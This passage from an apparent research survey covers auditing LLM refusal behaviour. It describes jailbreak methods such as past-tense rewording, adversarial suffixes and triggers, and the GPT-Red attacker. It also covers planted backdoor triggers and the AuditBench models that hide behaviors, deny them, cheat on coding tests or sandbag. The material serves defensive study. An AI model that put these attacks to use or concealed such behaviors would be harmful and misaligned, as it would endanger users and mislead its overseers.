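The training also changed the shape of the divergence curve. When Ma and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models under the same instructions, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Low divergence in the reply would not mean that the training had failed, because the safety decision now comes before the reply.

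To test whether the decision controls the reply, the researchers replaced the decision. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they forced a decision to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones remained far safer, so the training had also affected the replies. They then forced a decision to refuse and started the reply with harmful text. The trained Llama resisted short harmful openings well and longer ones less well. The trained Qwen3-8B was little better protected than its untrained version. Testing only the decision would not have revealed this difference.

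### What reasoning changes in the diagnosis

A chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to reconsider before it replies, but the first words of the reply may then only express a decision the model has already made. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this by generating five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and then five replies from each chain. In all four models, replies that followed the same chain were more alike than replies that followed different ones. For the safety-trained GPT-OSS-20B, the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused.

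The researchers then examined prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. Reasoning can thus move the vulnerable point from the beginning of the reply to the beginning of the chain of thought, or spread the decision over a longer passage.

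Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They trained probes on four models' internal activations at the first token of reasoning. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95 at distinguishing eventual refusal from compliance, where 0.5 is chance. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so an auditor can't use it in place of the probes.

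They also cut each chain of thought after its first 20% and generated eight outcomes from that point. They measured variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split gives 1 and a 95-to-5 split gives 0.19. The average was below 0.2 in every model, so the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning off changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts. Where it mattered, reasoning improved either refusal of harmful requests or compliance with harmless ones, but never both in the same model.

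These results do not necessarily conflict with the evidence that the chain of thought influences refusal. An outcome can be predictable because the request is clearly harmful and the model reaches the same sound conclusion every time. Even when outcomes are predictable across a large set of prompts, the reasoning may still decide the outcome for some borderline requests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues selected such requests for their closer analysis.

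The vulnerable point can also come at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes models whose internal refusal signal stays strong through most of the reasoning, then drops sharply at the fixed tokens that close it. These models seem to conclude correctly that they should refuse, but then fail to do so.

For a reasoning model, the auditor therefore has to measure recovery at several points. The auditor can save the chains of thought from successful attacks, cut them after the first sentence, at regular intervals and just before the reply, and let the target continue from each cut. If the target often returns to refusing from the first cut but rarely from the last, the failure develops during the reasoning. If it still refuses from the last cut but complies once the reply has begun, the opening of the reply is the more likely weakness. When a company hides its model's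 reasoning, only the company can make this comparison.

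## Comparing models trained to refuse in different ways

Training the same attacker against several targets, then replaying each set of attacks on the other targets, best separates a target's weaknesses from the attacker's tendencies. Prompts that exploit a weakness of one target should work mostly on that target.

### The transfer table and the specificity score

Suppose the bookshop's owner fine-tunes three copies of the assistant to refuse different spoiler requests. Every request contains "ending" in the first copy's training data, "murderer" in the second's, and "twist" in the third's. The auditor trains a separate attacker against each copy, starting from the same initial attacker each time, then sends the successful attacks to all three copies and records the results in a transfer table.

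| Attacks developed against | Success on "ending" copy | Success on "murderer" copy | Success on "twist" copy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ending" copy | 60% | 30% | 20% | 35 |
| "Murderer" copy | 20% | 55% | 20% | 35 |
| "Twist" copy | 25% | 35% | 65% | 35 |

*Illustrative numbers.*

The specificity score is an attack set's success on its own target minus its average success on the other targets:

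S(i) = T(i, i) − average of T(i, j) over all j other than i,

where T(i, j) is the success rate on target j of attacks developed against target i. For the "ending" copy, this is 60 − (30 + 20)/2 = 35 points. Those attacks avoid the word "ending", but many still mention a murderer or a twist, so the other copies refuse them.

Suppose the owner instead trains all three copies on the same spoiler requests, all of which contain the word "ending", but uses a different training method for each.

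| Attacks developed against | Success on fine-tuned copy | Success on preference-trained copy | Success on reasoning copy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 50% | 55% | 45% | 0 |
| Preference-trained copy | 60% | 55% | 50% | 0 |
| Reasoning copy | 40% | 50% | 45% | 0 |

*Illustrative numbers.*

Here the attacks work about equally well on every copy, whichever one the attacker trained against.

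A single row can be misleading when one target is easier to attack than the rest. If every attack set succeeded 60% of the time on the "ending" copy and 20% of the time on the other two, the rows would score 40, −20 and −20, although no set was specific to any target. The three scores correctly average zero. Averaging over the whole table cancels constant differences in how vulnerable the targets are or how strong the attack sets are, so an auditor should report the average alongside the separate rows.

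As in controlled rewriting, the auditor should measure every rate on new replies, including each attacker's rate against its own target. Counting the logged successes would raise only the rates on the diagonal of the table, where each attacker is paired with its own target, and would make the attacks appear target-specific even if they were not.

### What each result supports

A high score shows that the attacker found something that works on one target and not on the others, but refusal training may not be the cause. Two models trained identically except for the random order of the examples can still differ in small ways that an attacker could exploit. The auditor can measure this effect by including such a pair in the table. If attacks on one model in the pair scored 25 points of specificity against the other, the difference in training data could explain only about 10 of the bookshop's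 35 points.

The next step is to compare the prompts in different rows. If the attacker thanks the assistant in 80% of prompts in every row, the thanks are probably a general pattern in the attacker's prompts. If prompts avoid "ending" only in the row for the "ending" copy, "ending" is a candidate cue to test by controlled rewriting.

A score near zero may mean that the targets share a weakness, either because their developers used similar refusal examples, as in the second table, or because the targets inherited it from the same pretrained model. The attacks may also exploit something that affects almost any model, or the judge may make the same mistake about every target's replies. High transfer is therefore no reason to dismiss a finding as the attacker's habit. A habit can also coincide with a shared weakness, since training may leave the attacker's prompts unchanged if they already work.

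To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can add a fourth copy that starts from the same pretrained model but learns refusal from different examples. If the attacks fail on it, the shared examples are the likely cause. If they succeed, the weakness more likely comes from the pretrained model or affects models in general. Testing the attacks on a model from another family would help tell which.

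Low success on a replayed attack doesn't mean the receiving model is safe. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on attacks that the training procedure kept updating. They tested the model at several stages of training with a fixed set of older attacks, and at three of those stages they also tested it with new attacks generated for that stage.

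| Training step | Fixed attacks succeed | New attacks succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

*Results for the adversarially trained model in Lan and colleagues. The new attacks shown are optimized strings added to the request.*

At step 50, neither the fixed nor the new attacks worked, but the model also refused every harmless look-alike. A transfer table should therefore have a column for harmless requests, and an auditor should judge a target's vulnerability by attacks developed against that target.

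### GPT-Red and its nine defenders

The largest published experiment of this kind is part of OpenAI's July 2026 work on GPT-Red. In an early training run, Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine "defenders", their term for targets, which were frozen so that they did not learn from the attacks. After training, the researchers replayed the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. Attacks that succeeded against one defender did not always work on the others.

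The attacker could tailor its prompts by testing drafts on the defender. It could read the defender's reply to a draft, and often the probabilities the defender gave to each token, then revise the draft and submit only the final version. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to look for the particular weaknesses of whichever model it faced.

The same attacker wrote all nine sets of attacks, so differences between the sets must come from the defenders or from chance, not from the attacker's habits. But repeatedly revising a prompt against one model will tend to fit it to that model's quirks, even if all nine models had the same training. The replay included no identically trained models to show how much of the attacks' specificity arose this way. It also did not relate the defenders' weaknesses to how OpenAI had trained each model.

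The researchers used many defenders because training against a single one had often caused mode collapse in preliminary runs. With several defenders that resisted different attacks, no single strategy worked everywhere, so the attacker had to probe. An auditor who trains an attacker against one target may get a sample with little variety, but an attacker trained against several may reuse prompts it learned on one target against the others, which would lower the specificity score. Running both versions would show how much the result depends on this choice.

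OpenAI trained the full GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders learn at the same time. It rewarded the attacker for causing valid failures and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders learned to resist one strategy, the attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. In a smaller experiment, attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to collapse.

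Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Much of their success there evidently depended on each model's general vulnerability. Averaging over a transfer table removes this kind of difference.

OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red, its attacker model, in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself in training GPT-5.6. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and withheld the stronger half for evaluation, along with whole datasets and all the coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these withheld sets. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for a separate exercise, fewer than 4% succeeded.

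These are large gains for a defender, but they make it hard to compare GPT-5.6 fairly with other models in a transfer table. The low attack success rates against it partly reflect its training against this attacker, so a fair comparison would need an attacker that none of the models had trained against.

GPT-Red's main limitation for auditing refusal is that it focuses on prompt injection. To resist an instruction hidden in a web page, a model must distinguish its user from other sources of text, which is a different skill from declining a harmful request. The nine-defender experiment is good evidence that one attacker can find different weaknesses in different models, but not that those weaknesses come from refusal training.

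### Poor transfer among 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, studied refusal directly, with a simpler attack. A search procedure looks for a string of 20 tokens, usually nonsense, that makes a model answer harmful requests when appended to them. Earlier research had suggested that such strings, called triggers, also work on many other models.

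Meade and colleagues tested triggers on 13 open models and measured how many percentage points each trigger added to the rate of harmful replies. Triggers made using three combinations of other models added almost nothing to the rates of the six models that had received preference training for safety. Several models that had learned to refuse by fine-tuning alone were much more susceptible. An earlier study had found that triggers transfer well between models, and Meade and colleagues reproduced that result on the study's original models, so the disagreement comes mostly from testing a wider range of models.

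The preference-trained models often had low specificity scores even when their triggers transferred poorly. Triggers optimized directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 added an average of only 4 points on that model, so their specificity score would be just 4 even if they added nothing on other models. The search had mostly failed to find weaknesses in that model, so the triggers can't show whether its weaknesses are unique to it.

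The researchers trained one of the fine-tuned models on replies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It refused plainly worded harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models did. After 100 steps of the search, however, triggers raised its rate of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points, while the chat model's rate did not rise. Imitating the chat model's refusals did not reproduce its robustness to triggers, and testing only plain requests would not have revealed the difference.

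The study's only controlled comparison doesn't show that preference training makes refusal more robust than fine-tuning does. Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with each method, and triggers worked about equally well on both versions. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data insufficient, for preference training to work properly. The gap among the larger models may also have come from their data or from the extensive human red teaming that some of them had received, rather than from the training method.

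### When attacks do transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, provide the best evidence that high transfer can reflect a shared weakness. They sent 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open models, collected ten replies to each, and compared every pair of models. They measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the most similar internal activations in each model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped.

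Attacks that worked well on one model also tended to work well on another whenever the two models were very similar. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs. Similarity and attack transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To make models more similar, the researchers then fine-tuned a student model on a teacher model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with refusals the student had generated. In one of three student-teacher pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, even though the fine-tuning data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

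Ordinary training teaches models to represent text in similar ways, so two targets can share weaknesses without sharing any refusal examples. This complicates the interpretation of a zero score. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks do not succeed merely because safety training fails to generalize. They compare each student before and after it is fine-tuned on its teacher's replies. A student trained on an unrelated model's replies would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the improvement came from imitating that particular teacher.

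Attacks can also transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 adversarial suffixes for each of four models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen 2.5, while suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama. Averaging the two rates would have hidden this difference, so an auditor should keep them separate.

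The same study connects transfer to the refusal direction. For each combination of a request and a string, the researchers calculated

push = h(request) · r − h(request with string) · r,

where h is the model's activation and r its refusal direction. A larger push means that the string moved the activation further away from refusal. Within each of the four models, strings with a larger push were more likely to work on requests they had not been optimized for. In Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21, when the other measures were at their averages. In Llama 3.2, it multiplied them by about 2.9.

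For strings transferred from Llama to Qwen, the factor was about 3.8. From Qwen to Llama, too few strings succeeded to show a reliable relationship. The researchers also reworded requests to change their coordinate along the refusal direction. Success changed in the expected direction, but the correlation was weak (−0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama). The study partly explains which attacks transfer in terms of the models' internals, but its four models differ in much more than how they learned to refuse.

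### Three training methods on three models

To isolate the effect of refusal training, researchers have to start from the same pretrained model and change only the training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came close to this in September 2026. They trained pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on replies;
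- reasoning fine-tuning, in which each reply follows a written explanation of why the request is safe or harmful;
- ORPO, a form of preference training.

They tested the models on 420 harmful requests, most of them in one of six fixed attack formats, and on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Llama: attacks succeed | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma: attacks succeed | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: attacks succeed | Qwen: harmless refused |
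|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 6% | 72% | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| Supervised | 34% | 60% | 31% | 36% | 7% | 62% |
| Reasoning | 7% | 43% | 8% | 1% | 4% | 24% |
| ORPO | 1% | 34% | 0% | 32% | 4% | 32% |

*Rounded results from Nguyen and colleagues.*

Supervised fine-tuning was the worst of the three methods on both measures in every model. ORPO stopped the most attacks in Llama and Gemma, but in Gemma it caused far more over-refusal than the reasoning method. On another set of 2,000 attacks, ORPO did best in all three models. The reasoning method was little better than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and no better in Qwen.

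Differences between ORPO and the other two methods may come partly from the training data. The other two used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless. ORPO requires both a preferred and a rejected reply for every prompt, so the researchers built a different training set for it, with 11,179 prompts matched to an existing safety dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared refusal directions. In all three models, the directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning training. The reasoning versions also lacked the sharp peak in the middle layers that the other two versions showed in Llama and Qwen. These differences may be partly because the reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen write an explanation before they answer, so at the end of the prompt they are about to start reasoning rather than refusing.

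To find the components responsible for refusal, the researchers used activation patching. They run the model on a harmful prompt but replace the activation of one component with its activation on a harmless prompt. The effect is

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful),

where L is the gap between the model's scores for its likeliest refusing and complying tokens. An effect of 1 means that the replacement alone makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, and 0 means that it changes nothing. A negative effect means that the component had been holding refusal back.

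In Llama, the most influential component after supervised fine-tuning was a single attention head, which moves information between tokens. Its effect was −0.33, compared with −0.20 after reasoning training and −0.15 after ORPO. After reasoning training, the largest effect (0.90) came from a component that processes each token separately. Such components also dominated in Qwen under all three methods.

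Supervised fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to attacks that reframe a request, for example as role-play. The researchers say this is because refusal in these models depends on attention heads, which they describe as sensitive to wording. Qwen resisted such attacks better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests.

The explanation is plausible for Llama but doesn't fit Gemma. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effects fairly evenly over many components, but attacks succeeded 31% of the time after one and never after the other. The contrast with Qwen is also hard to interpret, because Qwen differs from the other models in its pretraining as well as its refusal components. Nguyen and colleagues describe the internal structure only as "consistent with" the attack results. They used fixed formats, with 60 requests in each, so the study has no learned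 attacker and no transfer table.

### Training that changes the internals

Other researchers have studied how training shapes the refusal signal. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations in ways chosen to cause failures, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The related method ReFAT removes the refusal direction during training, but latent adversarial training can also disturb activations in other directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model: the original, one trained further on disturbed activations, and one trained further on disturbed input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer).

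The disturbances concentrated the refusal signal, although the researchers had expected them to scatter it. In the resulting model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the version trained on disturbed embeddings.

The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction and sent it 520 harmful requests. The latent-trained version still refused 17%, the original 20%, and the embedding-trained version 38%. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence that latent training made the model easier to attack in this way. A clearer finding is that when the researchers swapped directions between models, the direction from the latent-trained version suppressed refusal most effectively in all three.

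This is a transfer table for edits to activations instead of prompts. The result suggests that the three versions share much of their refusal mechanism, but it doesn't show which prompts would work on them. An attacker that can only write text might be unable to produce the change that the researchers made directly.

The wording of refusals can also leave an internal trace. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a model with one billion parameters using stable rank, which measures roughly how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. For the first tokens of the refusals in a training set, it has a simple form:

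stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token).

If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, while ten equally common openings give 10. Labunets found that more varied openings can spread the changes training makes to activations over more directions, and that removing a single direction then disables refusal less effectively. A developer could therefore partly predict from the training data how vulnerable a model is to this kind of edit, but the study tested this by editing activations, not with adversarial prompts.

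### Whether the attacks match the mechanisms

No study has yet shown that differences between attack samples match differences in internal mechanism. Showing this would require attack samples from the same learned attacker, targets that differ only in refusal training, and internal measurements of each target. GPT-Red provides the attack samples, and Nguyen and colleagues come close to providing the targets and measurements. Ball and colleagues show that an internal measurement can help predict whether string attacks transfer.

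Where researchers have measured both attack success and internal changes in the same models, the two correspond poorly. In the study by Lan and colleagues, the layer that best controlled refusal moved from late in the network to early after step 100, and attacks began to succeed again by step 250. The comparison model, which had received ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, weakens the apparent link between these changes. Its controlling layer also moved, and earlier, but the fixed attacks succeeded at least half the time at every stage measured. Its internal directions also changed more overall, although it was less robust.

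The results of Nguyen and colleagues conflict in another way. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning and with ORPO have the most similar refusal directions, but in Llama and Gemma, the models trained with reasoning and with ORPO are the most alike in their vulnerability to changes of framing. A similar direction therefore doesn't guarantee similar weaknesses, at least against fixed attack formats.

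The nine models in that study would be well suited to testing whether similar refusal directions lead to similar weaknesses. If they do, attacks from a learned attacker should transfer best between the supervised and ORPO versions of each underlying model. There are three pairs of methods, so the predicted pair would come first in all three underlying models by chance about 4% of the time (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). An auditor who ran this test should also train each version a second time, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation between training runs for an effect of the method.

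## Testing the audit with planted shortcuts and repairs

An auditor who has confirmed several surface cues in a real model can't tell how many others remain, because nobody knows everything the model learned. Someone can measure what an audit misses by planting shortcuts in a model and seeing which ones the auditor finds. The auditor can check a single finding by training the target not to depend on the suspected cue, then training a new attacker against the retrained target.

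### Planting the shortcuts

Suppose a colleague of the bookshop's owner fine-tunes four copies of the assistant and plants three shortcuts in each. In the first copy's training data, a third of the spoiler requests contain the word "ending", a third are numbered lists, and a third begin with a greeting. None of the ordinary questions has any of these features, so the copy can learn to refuse any request that has one. The other copies get different shortcuts, including some that depend on two features appearing together.

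The colleague also trains two clean control models. Their training data contain the same features, but each appears as often in spoiler requests as in ordinary questions, so none predicts a refusal. The controls should refuse about as often as the other copies, so that the auditor can't identify them by their refusal rates.

Before the audit starts, the colleague uses controlled rewriting to confirm that each copy learned its shortcuts, because models don't learn every pattern in their data equally well. Kim and Kim's five single-word models are close to what this test needs, but the one for "kill" barely learned its shortcut. Counting an unlearned shortcut as a miss would unfairly lower the auditor's score.

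The auditor then receives all six models in random order and a fixed query budget, but isn't told how many shortcuts there are or which models are clean. The auditor submits a list of features, each with a rule for recognizing it, and someone else compares the list with the planted shortcuts using criteria written in advance. Without those criteria, a vague entry such as "asks about the plot" might count as finding the word "ending".

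### Scoring the auditor's report

Suppose the auditor reports 15 features in the four altered copies, and 9 of them match the 12 planted shortcuts. The numbers are invented. Two scores summarize the result:

precision = correct features / reported features = 9/15 = 60%

recall = correct features / planted features = 9/12 = 75%.

An auditor can usually raise recall by reporting more features, but this lowers precision, so neither score means much without the other. Twelve shortcuts are also too few to estimate recall precisely. Finding 9 of 12 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so this test couldn't show that the audit is better than a method that found 7.

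If the auditor also reported four of the six wrong answers for the clean controls, the planted data can't be responsible for those four. They may be artifacts of the attacker or real shortcuts that every copy inherited from the original assistant. Suppose controlled rewriting shows that three of them do change refusal. Then the auditor was right about those three, so 12 of the 15 reported features are real and the 60% understates how far the owner can trust the report.

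Recall can also be broken down by stage. Suppose 11 of the 12 shortcuts influenced which attacks succeeded, the auditor named 10 of those, and controlled rewriting confirmed 9:

11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 = 75%.

In this case each stage loses one shortcut. If the attacks had exploited only 9 shortcuts and the auditor had found all of them, recall would be the same, but improving it would require a better attacker instead of a better way of reading the log.

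### Cheaper methods the audit has to beat

Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, so the audit should find shortcuts that simpler methods miss. The comparison should use the same models and scoring for every method.

For a developer, the strongest alternative to this audit is probably inspecting the training data. Chen and colleagues found which opening words led their model to refuse by counting how the training questions began. Murray and colleagues built a more general tool, TURF, which starts from a faulty reply. It finds the 1,000 descriptions of training replies that most resemble the fault, then counts which features the corresponding prompts share. Tülu 3 sometimes answered with unrequested code, and TURF linked this to very formal vocabulary, which it counted in 831 of the 1,000 prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85% of them in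 one coding dataset.

Data inspection has an advantage in a planted test, because the colleague put the pattern in the data. It would also find patterns that the model never learned, so its recall may be high and its precision low. If it recovered 10 of the 12 shortcuts, including 8 of the 9 that the auditor found, the attacks would have found one shortcut that inspection missed. An outside auditor usually has no access to the data and would have to compare the audit with methods other than data inspection.

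One of these is an over-refusal test, which would catch a cue like "Share" in Chen and colleagues' study but probably miss cues that suppress refusal. Another is token attribution, such as the token sensitivity scores Liu and colleagues used. It can rank words only in prompts the auditor already has, and it handles formats and combinations poorly.

### The 2024 trigger competition

The closest real test of this kind used planted triggers, strings that switch off a model's refusals. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest built on five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The organizers trained each copy to be harmless but corrupted a quarter of the preference data so that the copy would comply with any request ending in a secret string. Contestants had to find the five strings. A reward model scored how harmful the replies became, with lower scores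 meaning more harm.

Twelve teams entered. Across the five models, the planted strings scored a total of −37.7 and unaltered prompts a total of 12.0. The top three entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. On the fifth model, only the top two entries came close to the planted string.

The results for the fourth model are the most relevant to an audit. The second-place contestant recovered the planted string exactly, which scored −5.2. The winning team scored −7.1 on that model with a string that shared no token with the planted one. The winning string was the more effective attack, but it revealed nothing about what the organizers had put in the data. A learned attacker is rewarded for the same kind of success, so it too could find a powerful prompt that reveals little about what the target learned in training.

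Both leading teams also had help that an auditor would normally lack. They compared each token's internal representation across the models, expecting the tokens in a trigger to differ most. This reduced the search from about 32,000 tokens to a few dozen for four of the models. Rando and colleagues point out that developers are unlikely to have several otherwise identical models with different triggers. The organizers had also hinted that some strings were readable English, which the second-place contestant used to guess missing pieces of a phrase.

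### Planted features in image models

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. The triggers were small patches (such as a smiley face), visual styles and ordinary objects. For instance, the model tended to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

The researchers then used nine tools to generate images that should reveal the triggers, and showed the results to 1,000 people. Each person had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool got people above 50% on average, and none worked for the visual styles. Showing people the output of all nine tools together worked best, but the improvement was within the margin of error. Auditing refusals is harder because the auditor has no list of candidates to choose from.

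The study also tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model. Even on images that contained the trigger, most had trouble doing better than a simple edge detector. Text may be easier, because a prompt has far fewer parts than an image. When Chen and colleagues hid single words from their model, the two opening words they suspected did stand out.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

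More recent studies plant whole behaviors instead of triggers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is giving only positive feedback to people from a particular company, and another is inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behavior using example conversations in some versions and documents describing the behavior in others. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behavior.

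An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. This measure resembles recall but ignores precision, because nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. The agent also never had to recognize an unmodified model. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Newer investigator models would probably do better.

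How the researchers planted the behavior mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and whose training had explicitly penalized confessions. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the bookshop's colleague plants every shortcut in the same way, the measured recall may not apply to shortcuts that arise differently.

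Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse. When it received summaries from another auditing program, it identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models with a strong concern for animals in only 37, down from 60, because the summaries had drawn its attention to other possibilities. An attack log dominated by one style could distract an auditor in the same way.

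In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Some faults may also be hard to find through conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which ordinary access to the models' replies wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

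### Why natural shortcuts may be harder to find

All three studies probably overstate how well the same methods would work on an ordinary model. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong association. Their patches and styles changed the classifier's answer in 82% to 100% of test images. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, while a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out.

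A natural shortcut can also come from very little data. Tülu 3 learned to deny true statements about who invented what, and Murray and colleagues traced this to about 250 examples in a training set of 940,000. By comparison, the organizers of the trigger competition corrupted 25% of their training set.

Planting can also make a shortcut harder to find. A learned attacker that writes fluent English would almost never try a random string of punctuation, so it would miss such a trigger however strong it was. The colleague should plant features that the starting attacker sometimes produces, and plant them at several strengths. If an auditor finds 90% of the shortcuts that change refusal by 60 points and 20% of those that change it by 10 points, overall recall depends mostly on how many of each the colleague planted. Recall at each strength is more useful because the auditor can compare those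 strengths with the sizes of the cue effects in a real target.

### Repairing the target and attacking it again

Planted shortcuts measure how reliable the method is in general, while a repair tests one diagnosis. Suppose the auditor concludes that the bookshop assistant gives away plots because customers claim to run a book club. The owner adds training examples in which book-club hosts ask for spoilers and are refused, and others in which hosts ask harmless questions and get proper answers. The auditor then trains a new attacker from the starting attacker, with no record of what worked before. Reusing the old attacker's prompts would show only whether the repair stopped those prompts, much as GPT-5.6's resistance to an attacker it had trained against reveals little about other attackers.

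A style can stop working and still appear in the log. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, hosts made up 10% of the starting prompts and 73% of the trained ones. If the repair reduced their success rate from 80% to zero, the formula predicts that they would still make up about 5% of the fresh attacker's prompts. The auditor therefore has to check success rates and compare the style's share with its starting share.

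If the style disappears in this sense and the assistant still answers harmless questions, that supports the diagnosis. But the assistant may have improved just because of the additional refusal training. To check this, the owner can train another copy on the same number of spoiler requests and harmless questions, without mentioning a book club in any of them. If the style disappears for that copy too, the repair did not depend on the diagnosis.

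The style may return in a variant, such as the fresh attacker posing as a librarian or a teacher preparing a lesson. In that case, the assistant was probably reacting to any professional reason for knowing the plot, and the auditor described the cue too narrowly. If each repair leads to another variant and the variants share no obvious feature, the auditor should consider whether refusal is shallow in output.

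If the style persists but prompts from hosts no longer succeed, the style is a habit of the attacker. If those prompts still succeed, the auditor can remove the book-club claim and see whether the target model refuses more often. If it does, the training failed to remove the model's dependence on the claim. If removing the claim makes no difference, the diagnosis was wrong, and something else in the prompts is responsible.

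The fresh attacker might also adopt an unrelated style. That doesn't count against the diagnosis, because an attacker that loses its best method will use the next best.

### The past-tense finding and its repair

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) shows how a repair can work and still leave the diagnosis uncertain. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 88% with the past tense, and to 61% with the future tense. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 53% with the past tense and 5% with the future tense. In these models, which are long out of date, tense therefore seems to matter beyond the effect of rewording a request as a question.

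The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They varied how much ordinary conversation they mixed into the training data.

| Past-tense refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
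| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

*Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Andriushchenko and Flammarion, with up to 20 rewrites per request.*

The added examples closed the gap, but over-refusal also rose, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing more often in general. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the table doesn't show whether the repaired models would also refuse harmless questions about history.

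The retest used the same rewriting method as the original attack, so a fresh attacker might have found a variant that still worked. The repair also doesn't establish why the weakness existed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the original training data may have contained more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models regard questions about history as more benign. Adding refusals to the training data could fix the problem in either case.

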